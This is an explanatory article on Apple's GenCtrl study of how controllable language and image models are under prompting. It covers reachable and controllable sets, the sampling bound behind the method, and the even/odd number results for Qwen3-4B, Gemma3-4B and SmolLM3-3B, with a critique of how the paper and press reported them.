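# Apple's GenCtrl study of how controllable language and image models are

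## What did the study ask, and what does "controllable" mean in it?

GenCtrl is a method for testing whether a user can get a generative AI model to produce a requested output. Generative models are trained on large collections of examples to produce new text, pictures or other material. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *GenCtrl*, published open-source software with it, and tried it on language models and text-to-image models. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture.

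The study takes its definitions from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to work out how far they can control a machine with the inputs they have. For example, before anyone writes a program to turn a spacecraft with a broken thruster toward a star, an engineer will want to know whether the remaining thrusters can point it there, and whether they can do so from any starting position. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues ask which outputs a user can get from a generative model from one particular starting point, and which from every starting point. They leave to future work the problem of choosing inputs that lead to a wanted output, which engineers call controller design.

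GenCtrl found that no model or prompting style gave control on every task. The results varied with the model, the task and the text already in the conversation, even when the request was only for an even or an odd number.

Seven people wrote the paper. The lead author, Emily Cheng, is a doctoral student in linguistics at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. According to Cheng's *CV 2026*, she worked out the statistical bounds as an intern at Apple in the summer of 2025. The second author, Carmen Amo Alonso, is at Stanford. Her laboratory's profile, Stanford ASL's *Carmen Amo Alonso*, lists a 2023 doctorate from Caltech in control and dynamical systems. The other five (Federico Danieli, Arno Blaas, Luca Zappella, Pau Rodríguez and Xavier Suau) work at Apple. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* credited researchers from Apple and Universitat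 Pompeu Fabra but left out Stanford.

The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 9 January 2026. It passed peer review at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, which met in Rio de Janeiro that April. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. The conference's poster page lists the paper under a slightly different title, *A Formal Controllability Toolkit for Black-Box Generative Models*.

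### What steering takes for granted

Most people steer a model by prompting, which means writing what they want. Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. Or they can change the numbers inside it while it runs, which is called activation steering or representation engineering. The definitions in *GenCtrl* cover all of these methods, but its experiments use only prompting.

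A prompt can come with or without worked examples. In a zero-shot request the user simply states the task, for instance to write a string of five characters. A five-shot request puts five solved cases in front of it. For string length, the authors' five cases pair an instruction with a correct answer each time: "Hi" for two characters, "Hello" for five, "abcdefg" for seven, "Cars" for four and "classifier" for ten. (A model that has just read these can satisfy a request for five characters by copying.)

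How the software picks each token also matters. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most likely one, so the same prompt gives the same reply. It can instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, which gives more varied text. The paper's main experiments use greedy decoding, on the grounds that it better suits tasks with a definite goal, and an appendix repeats the language tasks with random draws.

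Cheng and colleagues argue that the growing number of methods for steering models share three assumptions that hardly anyone checks. The first is reachability, which means that the wanted output is possible with the given means of control and starting prompt. The second is controllability from any start, which the paper also calls universal controllability. It means that the wanted output stays possible whatever text the conversation already holds. The third is calibration, which means that the output follows from the value the user asked for.

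Each of these properties can fail without the others failing in the same way. Suppose a model opens every reply with "Sure, here it is:". It can't produce a one-character string, so reachability fails. Now suppose a model writes the single character when the conversation is empty, but adds a friendly preamble once the user has said "Hey". The output is then reachable from one starting prompt but not from the other. Finally, suppose a model always writes two characters more than the user asked for. It can produce many different lengths from any starting prompt, but never the requested length on the first try.

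These assumptions go unexamined because developers who test a new steering method usually report how often it works on average. An average gives little information about which outputs never occur, or in which particular conversations. Control theory has had terms for both for decades. Others had already applied control theory to language models, though Cheng and colleagues object that such work often rests on impractical assumptions.

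### A conversation as a control system

In the paper's running example, a user asks a model for a string of five characters. The model replies "A string", which has eight, counting the space. The user points this out and asks for another try, and the model replies "Cake", which has four. After one more correction, it replies "Cakes", which has five.

To describe this as a control system, Cheng and colleagues name its parts and give each a symbol.

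The *state* is the system's current text or picture. The initial state, x₀, is the starting prompt, which is whatever the conversation contains before the user makes the request. It may be empty or a greeting. The state is "A string" after the first turn (x₁), "Cake" after the second (x₂), and "Cakes" after the third (x₃). X is the set of all possible states.

The *input* is whatever the user adds. Here u₀ is the request for five characters, and u₁ and u₂ are the two corrections. U is the set of inputs the user, or the person running a test, can choose from.

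The *dynamics*, φ, is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. In a conversation that rule is the model itself, together with its decoding method:

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀ ; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

A chat model reads the whole conversation each time, so its reply at turn t depends on all the earlier replies and inputs. This differs slightly from textbook usage, in which the state alone captures everything about the past that matters for the future. The state here is the latest reply, which doesn't capture all of that, so φ takes the full history.

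The *readout*, h, turns an output into a measured value, yₜ = h(xₜ). For string length, h is a character count, and the measured values in the example are 8, 4 and 5. For formality, h is a second neural network that scores the text between 0 and 1. Y is the set of values under study, for example the lengths from 1 to 10.

Finally, time advances in turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. Most of the language experiments run for five turns. The paper calls these parts together a dialogue process (Definition 1). The same definition covers text-to-image models, with images in place of replies.

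The method needs no access to the inside of the model φ, only the ability to feed it inputs and measure its outputs. The same method therefore works for a language model and an image generator. For the same reason, a failed test does not show the cause of the failure, which GenCtrl lists among its limitations.

The user in the experiments also has little freedom. The tester draws a target value at random and inserts it into a fixed sentence. If the reply misses the target, the correction comes from a template, such as "The answer was too long. The request was for five characters and the reply had eight. Please try again." The formulas allow a new choice of input at every turn, but in these dialogues the only free choice is the target in the first message. A person who rephrased the request, or changed approach after two failures, would be working with a larger set U than the study used.

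### Reachable and controllable sets

With these parts in place the two central definitions are short. The reachable set (Definition 2) belongs to one starting prompt x₀, one set of inputs U and one turn t:

R(x₀, U, t) = { ỹ ∈ Y | ∃ u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ ∈ U and yₜ = ỹ }

The set contains every value ỹ for which some sequence of allowed inputs, starting from x₀, leads the model to an output whose measured value at turn t is exactly ỹ. One such sequence is enough, even if no user would ever find it.

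Each turn of a dialogue has its own reachable set. In the five-character example, the dialogue described above shows that 8 is in the reachable set for turn 1, 4 is in the set for turn 2, and 5 is in the set for turn 3. Finding the other values in each set would require more dialogues with other requests. Under greedy decoding, a given sequence of inputs always produces the same value, so the set is exactly defined. With random decoding, the same request may produce five characters one time and six the next, so the definition of "reaches" needs a threshold. GenCtrl counts a value as reached if it appears with probability at least p, which is set at 0.05.

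Controllability (Definition 3) adds the demand that the starting prompt should make no difference. A system is controllable on a set of values Y′ ⊆ Y if

∃ t ≥ 0 such that R(x₀, U, t) = Y′ ∀ x₀ ∈ X

that is, if there is some turn t at which the reachable set equals Y′ for every starting prompt.

The equals sign must be stricter than intended. Suppose a model can reach lengths 2, 3 and 5 after "Hi", and lengths 2, 3 and 8 after "Hello". It can reach 2 and 3 after either greeting, so it would be natural to call it controllable on {2, 3}. But the formula, read literally, requires both reachable sets to equal Y′, which is impossible because they differ from each other. The sentence introducing the definition requires only that every starting prompt be able to reach all the values in Y′, and perhaps others. An appendix likewise defines the controllable set as the intersection of the reachable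 sets of all starting prompts, meaning the values they have in common. The experiments follow this more sensible reading.

Adding inputs to U can enlarge a reachable set but never shrink it, since every sequence that worked before still works. The controllable set can only shrink or stay the same as starting prompts are added, because an output must be reachable from all of them to count. "Controllable" therefore describes a model together with a set of inputs, a collection of starting prompts and a way of measuring, all of which the tester picks. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not carry over when any of these change.

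Taken literally, "every starting prompt" is impractical because it includes every string anyone could type, even an instruction never to write an odd number. A single prompt like that would empty the controllable set of a model that behaves well everywhere else. GenCtrl therefore restricts the starting prompts to ordinary conversation openings unrelated to the task, obtained from another language model, Mistral-7B. It also relaxes the definition to allow a few exceptions.

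### Partial control: the four greetings

The relaxed notion is the α-controllable set (Definition 6). For each value y, let μ(y) be the share of starting prompts from which the model can reach y. The α-controllable set contains the values for which

μ(y) ≥ 1 − α

so α is the share of starting prompts a tester is prepared to write off for any given value. In all the experiments α is 0.1: a value counts if at least nine starting prompts in ten allow it.

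Cheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy example. There are four possible starting prompts, which are an empty conversation, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". The user can ask for a sentence of any length from 1 to 10. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can each be reached from exactly three of the four prompts, though not necessarily the same three each time. The paper doesn't specify which prompt fails for which length, so the table below shows one possible arrangement.

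| Starting prompt | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 5 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Hi" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Hello" | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Hey" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Share that reach it | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With α = 0.25, a length must be reached from at least 75% of the starting prompts. All four lengths meet that threshold, so the α-controllable set is {2, 3, 5, 8}, provided the other six lengths do worse. With α = 0.1, the threshold rises to 90%. Because the four greetings are equally likely, a length would have to be reached from all of them, so the set is empty. It is also empty under the strict definition, because each length is missed from one greeting, no matter which one.

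Each starting prompt in the table allows only three of the four lengths. A user who begins with "Hi", for example, can never get the fourth. This can happen because membership in the α-controllable set is decided separately for each value, so two values can both be in the set even if some starting prompts don't allow both. The gap can widen with more values. If ten lengths each fail from a different tenth of the starting prompts, all ten are in the set at α = 0.1, yet no starting prompt allows all of them. If there are only two values, such as even and odd, and both are in the set at α = 0.1, at least 80% of starting prompts must allow both.

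The paper condenses each result into one number, coverage (written "cvg"), the fraction of the possible values that lie in the estimated controllable set:

cvg = |Y ∩ Ĉₜ| / |Y|

where Ĉₜ is the estimate of that set at turn t and the vertical bars count the values. In the toy case, with α = 0.25, coverage is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. A model with coverage 1 is what the authors call fully controllable, and one with coverage 0 has no value that enough starting prompts share.

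Whole numbers and categories can be counted directly. A continuous measure, such as a formality score, has infinitely many possible values, and a model that answers typed requests can reach only scattered ones. GenCtrl therefore accepts any value within a set distance of the target, 0.1 in the experiments, and divides the scale into small intervals. Each interval or category is a bin and counts as one outcome.

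Coverage depends on what the tester includes in Y. A model that can produce strings of 1 to 8 characters from every start has coverage 0.8 if Y contains lengths 1 to 10, and 0.4 if Y contains lengths 1 to 20. This makes coverage hard to compare across tasks. Comparing models on the same task is fairer, provided the starting prompts and requests are the same.

### Why a controllable model can still be wrong

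The definitions so far don't depend on whether the model does what the user asks. The reachable set records which values came out, but not which request produced each one. For example, a hypothetical model might answer every request for an odd number with an even one, and every request for an even number with an odd one, from every starting prompt and after every correction. The two possible values, "even" and "odd", are both reachable from every starting prompt, so coverage is 1 and the model is fully controllable, even though its answers are always wrong.

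A model that writes an odd number when asked for an even one, and an even number when asked for an odd one, is still controllable, because someone who knew about the quirk could get either kind by asking for the opposite. In control theory, a controller is a rule that maps each wanted value to an input that produces it, and here the rule is to swap the two words. No such rule exists for a model that only ever writes even numbers, since neither request will produce an odd one. This is why control theorists check whether a system is controllable before they look for a controller.

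A model that does the reverse of what it is told is useless to an ordinary user, so the paper measures calibration separately. For numerical tasks, it compares requested and measured values in three ways, separately for each starting prompt. Spearman's correlation (ρ) is high if larger requests bring larger outputs, whatever the exact amounts. Pearson's correlation (R) is high if the outputs also rise in a straight line with the requests. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the requested and measured values, and it is zero only if every output is exactly right. For tasks with categories, such as even and odd, the paper uses accuracy and a related score called F1.

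The measures can disagree, so it helps to read them together. For example, if the model that always writes two characters too many also ignores corrections, it produces 3 to 12 characters when asked for 1 to 10. Both correlations are a perfect 1, the mean error is 2, and coverage of the lengths from 1 to 10 is 0.8, because the model never produces a string of one or two characters. The correlations alone would suggest a faultless model. GenCtrl's introduction loosely describes calibration as the output being "a direct function of the control variable". By that wording, even the model that swaps odd and even might count as calibrated, although its accuracy and mean error would reveal the fault.

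*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, by Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, distinguishes what a model can produce from whether a user with a particular goal can get the model to produce it, which the paper calls steerability. Controllability in *GenCtrl* falls somewhere between the two. It requires more than the model being able to produce an output, because from nearly every starting prompt, some allowed input must produce that output. But the user doesn't need to know which input that is, so controllability requires less than steerability.

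A model can also fail in the opposite way, with good calibration and poor control. For example, a model might give the right kind of number every time, except that after one in eight conversation openings it writes an even number whatever the request. If half the requests are for odd numbers, its accuracy is 15 in 16, or about 94%. But only 87.5% of starting prompts allow an odd number. At α = 0.1 the requirement is 90%, so "odd" drops out of the controllable set and coverage falls to 0.5. The study found gaps of this kind, between a high average and a value that some conversations never yield, in its own test with even and odd numbers.

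## How does the method find what a model can produce from one starting prompt?

Cheng and colleagues estimate a reachable set by sampling, because nobody can work it out by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a language model. The tester picks one starting prompt and one turn t. Then, m times, the tester draws a request at random, runs a fresh conversation to turn t and applies the readout to the reply. The measured values form the estimate, written R̂ₜ.

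The tester draws requests from the input distribution, which is the set of possible requests and feedback messages with their probabilities. For string length, the requests are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally likely. For formality, a request can be any number between 0 and 1. The feedback is automatic, so only the request varies.

The tester still has to decide how large m should be. Continuous measures such as formality are also a difficulty, because a finite list of exact scores takes up no length on the scale from 0 to 1.

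### The discrete bottleneck

A language model builds its replies from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. If the vocabulary has |Σ| tokens, there are |Σ|^τ possible texts of τ tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 100 tokens, the cap in the experiments with random decoding, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts, a huge but finite number. Even with no limit on length, the possible texts are countable, meaning that they could in principle be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The readout gives each text one score, so there can't be more scores than texts. The scale from 0 to 1 contains uncountably many numbers, so the scores can fall only on scattered points of it. Cheng and colleagues call this the discrete bottleneck.

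Greedy decoding narrows the set of values a model can produce from one starting prompt much further, because each input sequence then leads to only one measured value. With ten possible requests and automatic feedback, a model can produce at most ten values at any turn.

Image generators that always give the same picture for the same prompt also have the bottleneck, because typed prompts are countable. The bottleneck disappears if the tester controls the generator with a continuously adjustable setting, as in activation steering. It can also disappear if the generator uses random noise, since pictures are continuous in the mathematics.

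### Why a box around the results is too large

GenCtrl's sampling method grew out of one for physical systems, which Devonport and Arcak (2019) set out in *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification*. They run a system m times from random starts with random inputs, and take the smallest box that holds all the end states. If the system has n dimensions, the box has 2n faces, and they prove that

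m ≥ (2n/ε) log(2n/δ)

runs are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that another run ends outside the box is then at most ε. In their example, a powered leg brace helps its wearer stand up. The model has 18 dimensions, and with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001 the formula asks for 7,554 simulated runs.

The proof defines a slice at each of the box's 2n faces, at the outer edge of what the system can reach. Each run has probability ε/2n of landing in a given slice. If at least one run lands in every slice, the box extends into all of them, and the probability left outside is at most ε. All m runs miss a given slice with probability (1 − ε/2n)^m. Summing this over the 2n slices gives an upper bound on the chance that the box is too small.

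For a language model, the box is too big. Suppose every reply from some model scores either 0.1 or 0.9 for formality. In one dimension the box is an interval, here from 0.1 to 0.9, so it includes 0.5, a score the model never produces. A tester couldn't use this box to find the gaps in the model's range.

Cheng and colleagues also avoid the older result because, they say, its proof implies a continuous distribution of outputs. Devonport and Arcak write that the proof assumes only that the distribution is well defined. One line of the proof does treat each slice as holding no more than ε/2n of the probability, which can fail when a single value has a large share. But the proof only needs the region strictly beyond the box to hold no more than that, which remains true. The box method's answers are therefore correct for text too, but not useful.

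Devonport and Arcak draw the starting state at random along with the input, so their box describes what the system can reach from at least one possible starting state. GenCtrl instead fixes one starting prompt and repeats the whole procedure for others, so that it can later look for values that their reachable sets share.

### Cutting the scale into bins

GenCtrl replaces the box with a list of bins. Categories and whole numbers are bins already. For a continuous measure the tester chooses the tolerance, γ (gamma), and the reachable set becomes

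R^γ(x₀, U, t) = { ỹ ∈ Y | ∃ u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ ∈ U and ‖yₜ − ỹ‖∞ ≤ γ }

The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference on any one measure. If the tester measures both formality and sentence length, each difference must be within γ.

The method then covers the scale with as few bins of width γ as possible. With γ = 0.1, the formality scale needs 10 bins. The scale must have a lower and an upper limit, or the number of bins would be infinite. This is the only condition on what the method can measure.

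Two points in the same bin are never more than γ apart, so a single reply in a bin puts the whole bin within tolerance. The final estimate includes everything within γ of a value measured from the model's replies and, unlike the box, nothing farther away.

The tolerance is fairly generous, however, because a reply that scores 0.5 covers everything from 0.4 to 0.6. A model with only five distinct outputs could cover the entire formality scale if they scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

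### How many conversations are enough?

Theorem 1 gives the number of dialogues. Let N be the number of bins. If

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate R̂ₜ includes every bin that the model's output falls into with probability p or more. The symbols are:

- m, the number of independent dialogues from the one starting prompt;
- N, the number of bins;
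- p, the smallest probability that a bin must have for the guarantee to cover it;
- δ (delta), the largest acceptable probability that the estimate leaves out at least one such bin.

Results of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to p. The probability of failure is δ, so the confidence is 1 − δ, which is 95% when δ = 0.05. Cheng and colleagues call δ itself the "confidence" and report their results "with confidence δ = 0.05". Devonport and Arcak use the word in the same way.

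The proof starts with one bin whose probability is at least p. A single dialogue misses it with probability at most 1 − p. The dialogues are independent, so all m of them miss it with probability at most

(1 − p)^m

There may be several such bins, but never more than N. The chance that at least one of a group of events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. So the chance of missing at least one bin is at most

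N(1 − p)^m

The tester wants this to be no more than δ. Dividing by N and taking logarithms gives

m log(1 − p) ≤ log(δ/N)

Since 1 − p is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. This gives the second term in the theorem. The first term, N, is there because m dialogues can land in at most m different bins.

For ten bins, with p and δ both at 0.05, δ/N is 0.005. Its natural logarithm is −5.298, and that of 0.95 is −0.0513. The quotient is 103.3, so the tester needs 104 dialogues. The same calculation for other values, still with δ = 0.05, gives:

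| Smallest probability covered (p) | 2 bins | 10 bins | 80 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 72 | 104 | 144 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 368 | 528 | 735 | 757 |
| 0.001 | 3,688 | 5,296 | 7,375 | 7,598 |

Going from 10 bins to 100 increases the number of dialogues by less than half, while making p fifty times smaller multiplies it by about fifty. Tests that must detect rare outputs therefore need many more dialogues. The formula doesn't depend on the model or the number of turns, although a five-turn dialogue takes longer to run than a one-turn dialogue.

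The formality experiment used 204 dialogues per starting prompt instead of 104. It combines results from many starting prompts, so each estimate has to be more reliable. With ten bins, 204 dialogues correspond to a δ of about 0.0003.

### The check on Gemma3-4B

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google. The task was to control formality, using a zero-shot request, an empty starting prompt, a single turn and random decoding. To approximate the truth, they first collected and scored 10,000 replies and noted which bins held at least 5% of them. Then, for each of several sample sizes, they ran the sampling method 200 times and counted how often its estimate contained all of those bins.

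With 104 dialogues, the number given by the theorem, the estimate succeeded more than the required 95% of the time. About 40 dialogues would have been enough in this case.

The bound is loose partly because the proof allows for a worst case in which all N bins have exactly the threshold probability. Forty dialogues would miss a bin with a probability of exactly 5% about 13% of the time. Most of the bins that mattered for Gemma3-4B were presumably more common than that, or had close neighbours whose replies marked them too. The union bound also overestimates the number of dialogues needed when there are many bins. Probabilities add up to 1, so no more than 20 separate bins can have 5% each, and 117 dialogues would be enough at this threshold for any number of bins.

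The theorem is proven, so the experiment mainly shows how conservative the theorem is, and only for one model, task and starting prompt. A model whose replies are more spread out could need more than 40.

### What "unreachable" means

Cheng and colleagues write that a target outside the estimate is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that the target's probability is below p when requests come from the chosen input distribution, so the model may still be able to produce it. The 95% confidence level means that if a tester repeated the whole test many times, at most one estimate in twenty would omit a bin that meets the threshold.

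Suppose a model writes a one-character string in one dialogue out of fifty. That 2% probability is below the threshold p, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Such a string would still appear in about 88% of tests with 104 dialogues. The estimate would then include it, because the sampling procedure keeps every observed value, even those in bins that the definition discards for falling below p. In the other 12% of tests, the estimate would miss the value, although the model produces it regularly.

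Under greedy decoding, the only randomness is in which request is drawn. Suppose there are 100 equally likely requests, and exactly one produces a seven-character reply. The probability of a seven-character reply is 1%, even though that request produces one every time. A length of seven characters is therefore reachable under the exact definition of the reachable set, but it doesn't count under the threshold. With random decoding, p covers both the choice of request and the model's own randomness.

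The test cannot find an output that the model produces only in response to a request the tester never draws. If a model writes one-character strings only when someone asks for "a single letter", the tester will never see one, however many dialogues they run with the fixed wording.

In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) argue that turning a probabilistic bound into a certain one requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The tester also has to enlarge the estimate and assume something about the system, for example a limit on how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Nobody can verify such a limit for a language model from the outside, and changing one word of a prompt may change the reply completely.

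### When ten dialogues are enough

The experiments used only 10 dialogues per starting prompt for string length and only 2 for even and odd numbers, which looks like far too few. A value with a 5% probability would be absent from ten random dialogues about 60% of the time.

The likely reason is that greedy decoding leaves nothing to sample. The string-length task has ten possible requests. From a given starting prompt, each request leads to one fixed reply, which leads to one fixed correction, and so on to the fifth turn. Ten dialogues, one for each request, therefore give the exact reachable set, so Theorem 1, p and δ aren't needed.

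This works only if the tester runs every request once. If the tester instead drew ten times at random from the ten requests, with repeats allowed, only six or seven different ones would appear on average.

It also fails under random decoding, where a single run doesn't show everything a request can produce. According to the appendix with those results, the sample sizes are the same as for greedy decoding. If that means ten dialogues per starting prompt for string length, that is too few for the theorem to apply, since it would require at least 104. The model might still be able to produce a value that is missing from those results.

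### Average word length, where the threshold is too high

In another task, the model has to write a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters. With γ = 0.1, this range has about 80 bins. If the requests are spread evenly over the range and the model follows each one exactly, each bin receives about 1.25% of the replies, so none reaches the 5% threshold.

With p = 0.05, the definition counts none of this perfectly obedient model's outputs as reachable. The guarantee still holds, but only because there are no reachable outputs for the estimate to miss. According to the paper's analysis of sample sizes, p cannot exceed 1/N, each bin's share under an even spread, but all the experiments use 0.05, which is above that limit here. The other language tasks avoid this problem because an even spread gives each formality bin or string length 10%, and "even" and "odd" 50% each.

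The theorem still covers concentrated output. If a model often repeats the same few sentences whatever the request, the bins containing them can easily hold 5% of the output each, and the estimate will very probably include those bins.

The data are unaffected, because the sampling procedure uses p only to choose m, never to throw out a result. For this task the experiment used 450 dialogues per starting prompt, well above the 144 in the table. An obedient model's 450 replies would leave part of the range unmarked only if two neighbouring values were more than 0.2 apart or no value fell within 0.1 of an end, and the chance of either is about 1%. A low score on this task therefore reflects the model's replies, not the threshold.

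When a bin is missing, the published guarantee only rules out that its probability is 5% or more, and even the obedient model gives every bin less than that. The same 450 dialogues support a stronger conclusion if the tester solves the theorem's formula for p. With 80 bins and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that 450 dialogues from one starting prompt will reach every bin whose probability is 1.6% or more. Lowering that threshold to 1/80 (1.25%) would take 587 dialogues.

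Another option is to limit the total probability of everything the estimate leaves out, rather than the probability of each bin, as Devonport and Arcak's bound does. The simplest way is the holdout method that Dietrich and colleagues recommend. The tester builds the estimate from some of the runs and uses the rest only to count how many fall outside it. If none of the M held-out runs fall outside, then with confidence 1 − β, the chance that the next run falls outside is at most log(1/β)/M. In one of their examples, a simulated oscillator, they split 3,000 runs in half and bounded that chance below 1.8%. An older technique that used all 3,000 runs to build the estimate gave a bound of 3.5% and took 22 minutes instead of about 15 seconds.

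For average word length, a tester could build the estimate from 225 of the 450 dialogues and check it against the other 225. If none of those fell outside the estimate, the values it missed would together make up at most 1.3% of replies, at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of bins. Such guarantees are common in work on physical systems. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares the holdout method with conformal prediction and scenario optimization, and shows that the latter two produce identical estimates of the reachable set, with parallel guarantees.

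## What happened when models were asked for an even or an odd number?

One of the simplest tasks in *GenCtrl* is to write a positive whole number that is even or odd, as requested. Cheng and colleagues gave this task to three small chat models: Google's Gemma3-4B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B. The end of each name gives the model's rough size, so 4B means four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only Qwen3-4B produced both even and odd numbers from every starting prompt in the test.

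### Two requests and 61 openings

The main results come from five-shot prompting, which generally gave the best scores. The prompt begins with five solved examples whose answers are 31, 94726, 7, 200 and 2399, so odd and even alternate. Each includes an instruction to write only the integer, and the actual request follows in the same words. A model could pass by copying 7 or 200 from the examples.

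The zero-shot prompt is a single sentence asking for a strictly positive even or odd integer. It doesn't tell the model to reply with only the number, so the model is more likely to add other text on the first turn.

After a wrong reply, the model receives an automatic correction containing the parity the user wanted, what the model gave instead, and a request to try again with only the integer. The test uses the result after five turns, which allows up to four corrections. In the paper's sample dialogues for its formality task, the conversation stops once a reply is close enough to the request. If the even/odd dialogues stop the same way, a failure at turn five means the model missed five times in a row, four of them after a correction.

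The test used 61 starting prompts, which Mistral-7B generated with random decoding to make them more varied. Cheng and colleagues cite *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2024), which found that models need a longer interaction to succeed when a prompt conflicts with the task. The starting prompts avoid this difficulty because they are ordinary small talk unrelated to numbers.

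Because decoding was greedy and there were only two possible requests, each starting prompt had exactly two possible dialogues. The sample sizes in the paper's plot match this, with 61 starting prompts and 2 dialogues each, or 122 dialogues for each model and prompting style.

Qwen3-4B's perfect result is good evidence that the software asked for an even number once and an odd number once for each starting prompt. If it had drawn both requests at random, about half of the prompts would have received the same request twice, and a model that always obeyed would still have produced only one parity for those prompts.

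### The scores

To estimate the controllable set, Cheng and colleagues keep only the values that a model produced from every starting prompt they tried. A parity therefore counts toward coverage only if it appeared after all 61 of them. Because there are two parities, coverage can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Model | Coverage, greedy decoding | Agreement with the request, greedy decoding | Coverage, random decoding |
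|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00 | perfect | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.50 | near perfect | 1.00 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.00 | high on average | 1.00 |

Under greedy decoding, Gemma3-4B produced one of the parities from every starting prompt, but at least one starting prompt never led to the other. For SmolLM3-3B, at least one starting prompt never led to an even number, and at least one, possibly the same one, never led to an odd number.

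The two dialogues establish the result for each starting prompt, so the only uncertainty is how common such failures would be with other starting prompts.

### How accuracy can be high when coverage is zero

Accuracy is an average over dialogues, so a few failures hardly change it. The paper's estimate of coverage, however, depends on the worst starting prompt for each value. The results below are invented but use the study's sample sizes.

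| Starting prompt | Reply when asked for even | Reply when asked for odd | Values reached | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 ordinary openings | even | odd | even and odd | 118 of 118 |
| "Good morning!" | even | even | even only | 1 of 2 |
| "Any plans today?" | odd | odd | odd only | 1 of 2 |
| All 61 together | | | none in common | 120 of 122 |

An even number appears after 60 of the openings but never after "Any plans today?", and an odd number appears after 60 but never after "Good morning!". Neither value therefore counts toward coverage, which is 0 even though 98.4% of the replies were correct.

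If the model had answered both requests correctly after "Any plans today?", "even" would have stayed in the set, giving a coverage of 0.5 and an accuracy of 99.2%. If the one remaining mistake were also corrected, coverage would be 1. One dialogue out of 122 can therefore separate a perfect score from one like Gemma3-4B's, and one more can separate a score like Gemma3-4B's from one like SmolLM3-3B's.

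Each starting prompt has only two dialogues, so its accuracy must be 0%, 50% or 100%. At 100%, both parities are reachable. At 50%, one reply was right and the other wrong, so exactly one parity is missing. At 0%, coverage depends on the kind of mistake. For example, a model that gives an odd number when asked for an even one, and an even number when asked for an odd one, still reaches both parities, so its coverage is not lower.

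The estimate is also stricter than the definition it is based on. With α at 0.1, the definition counts a parity if at least 90% of starting prompts allow it, which would permit six misses in a sample of 61. The estimate rejects a parity after a single miss, so one that 98% of all starting prompts allow would fail about seven such tests in ten.

This matters for SmolLM3-3B because the paper describes its agreement with the requests as "near-perfect". If that means an accuracy above 95%, at most six of its 122 dialogues failed, so the model produced each parity from at least 55 of the 61 starting prompts, or 90.2%. Applying the 90% threshold directly to the sample would then have given SmolLM3-3B a coverage of 1.00 instead of 0.00.

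The zero still reflects a real fault, because after at least one harmless opening, a user with these messages couldn't get an even number, and the same was true of an odd number. But it doesn't show that such openings are common, and the high average suggests they aren't.

### Did Gemma succeed where SmolLM failed?

A common summary of this experiment is that Gemma3-4B can write an even or odd number on request and SmolLM3-3B can't. The Decoder opened its article on the study by writing that Gemma3-4B handles the task "with near-perfect calibration, while SmolLM3-3B fails completely".

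Both halves of that sentence have a basis in the paper, but Gemma3-4B's success was in calibration and SmolLM3-3B's complete failure was in coverage. Both models did well on calibration and fell short on coverage, which only Qwen3-4B passed. The Decoder reported Gemma3-4B's shortfall further down, writing that the model "struggled with complete controllability".

The paper makes the mistake easy to make. In the main text, Cheng and colleagues list Gemma3-4B's "strong results" on this task and on string length, with "near perfect calibration", but do not mention the coverage of 0.50. In the appendix, they instead stress that Gemma3-4B "surprisingly is not controllable to the full measurement-value space" on a task that is trivial for humans. The January preprint contains the same two contrasting accounts, with "almost perfect calibration" where the conference version has "near perfect calibration".

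Which measure matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants one odd number from a fresh conversation should look at accuracy, and would probably be satisfied with any of the three models. A developer whose program needs an odd number in every conversation, whatever the user said first, has more reason to look at coverage. That developer would learn more from the number of failing openings than from a score that falls to 0.5 after the first failure.

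### Replies that contain no readable number

The paper's bar chart sorts replies into even, odd, and a third category for those the software could not read as an integer. These might include "thirty-one" written in words, or a friendly sentence that continues the opening small talk. Depending on how the software extracts numbers, they might also include "Sure, how about 31?", which most people would count as odd.

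An unreadable reply is neither even nor odd, so it affects coverage the same way as a number of the wrong parity. If a model kept chatting after one opening and never gave a number for either request, that opening alone would reduce coverage to 0, while accuracy over the 122 dialogues would again be 98.4%.

Some of the failures may therefore be formatting errors, where the model could tell odd from even but did not write a bare integer. The coverage scores combine these errors with failures to choose an odd or even number as asked. The prompts ask for the integer alone, so a badly formatted reply still breaks an instruction and could stop a program that expects a number. But it is poor evidence that a model cannot produce an odd number.

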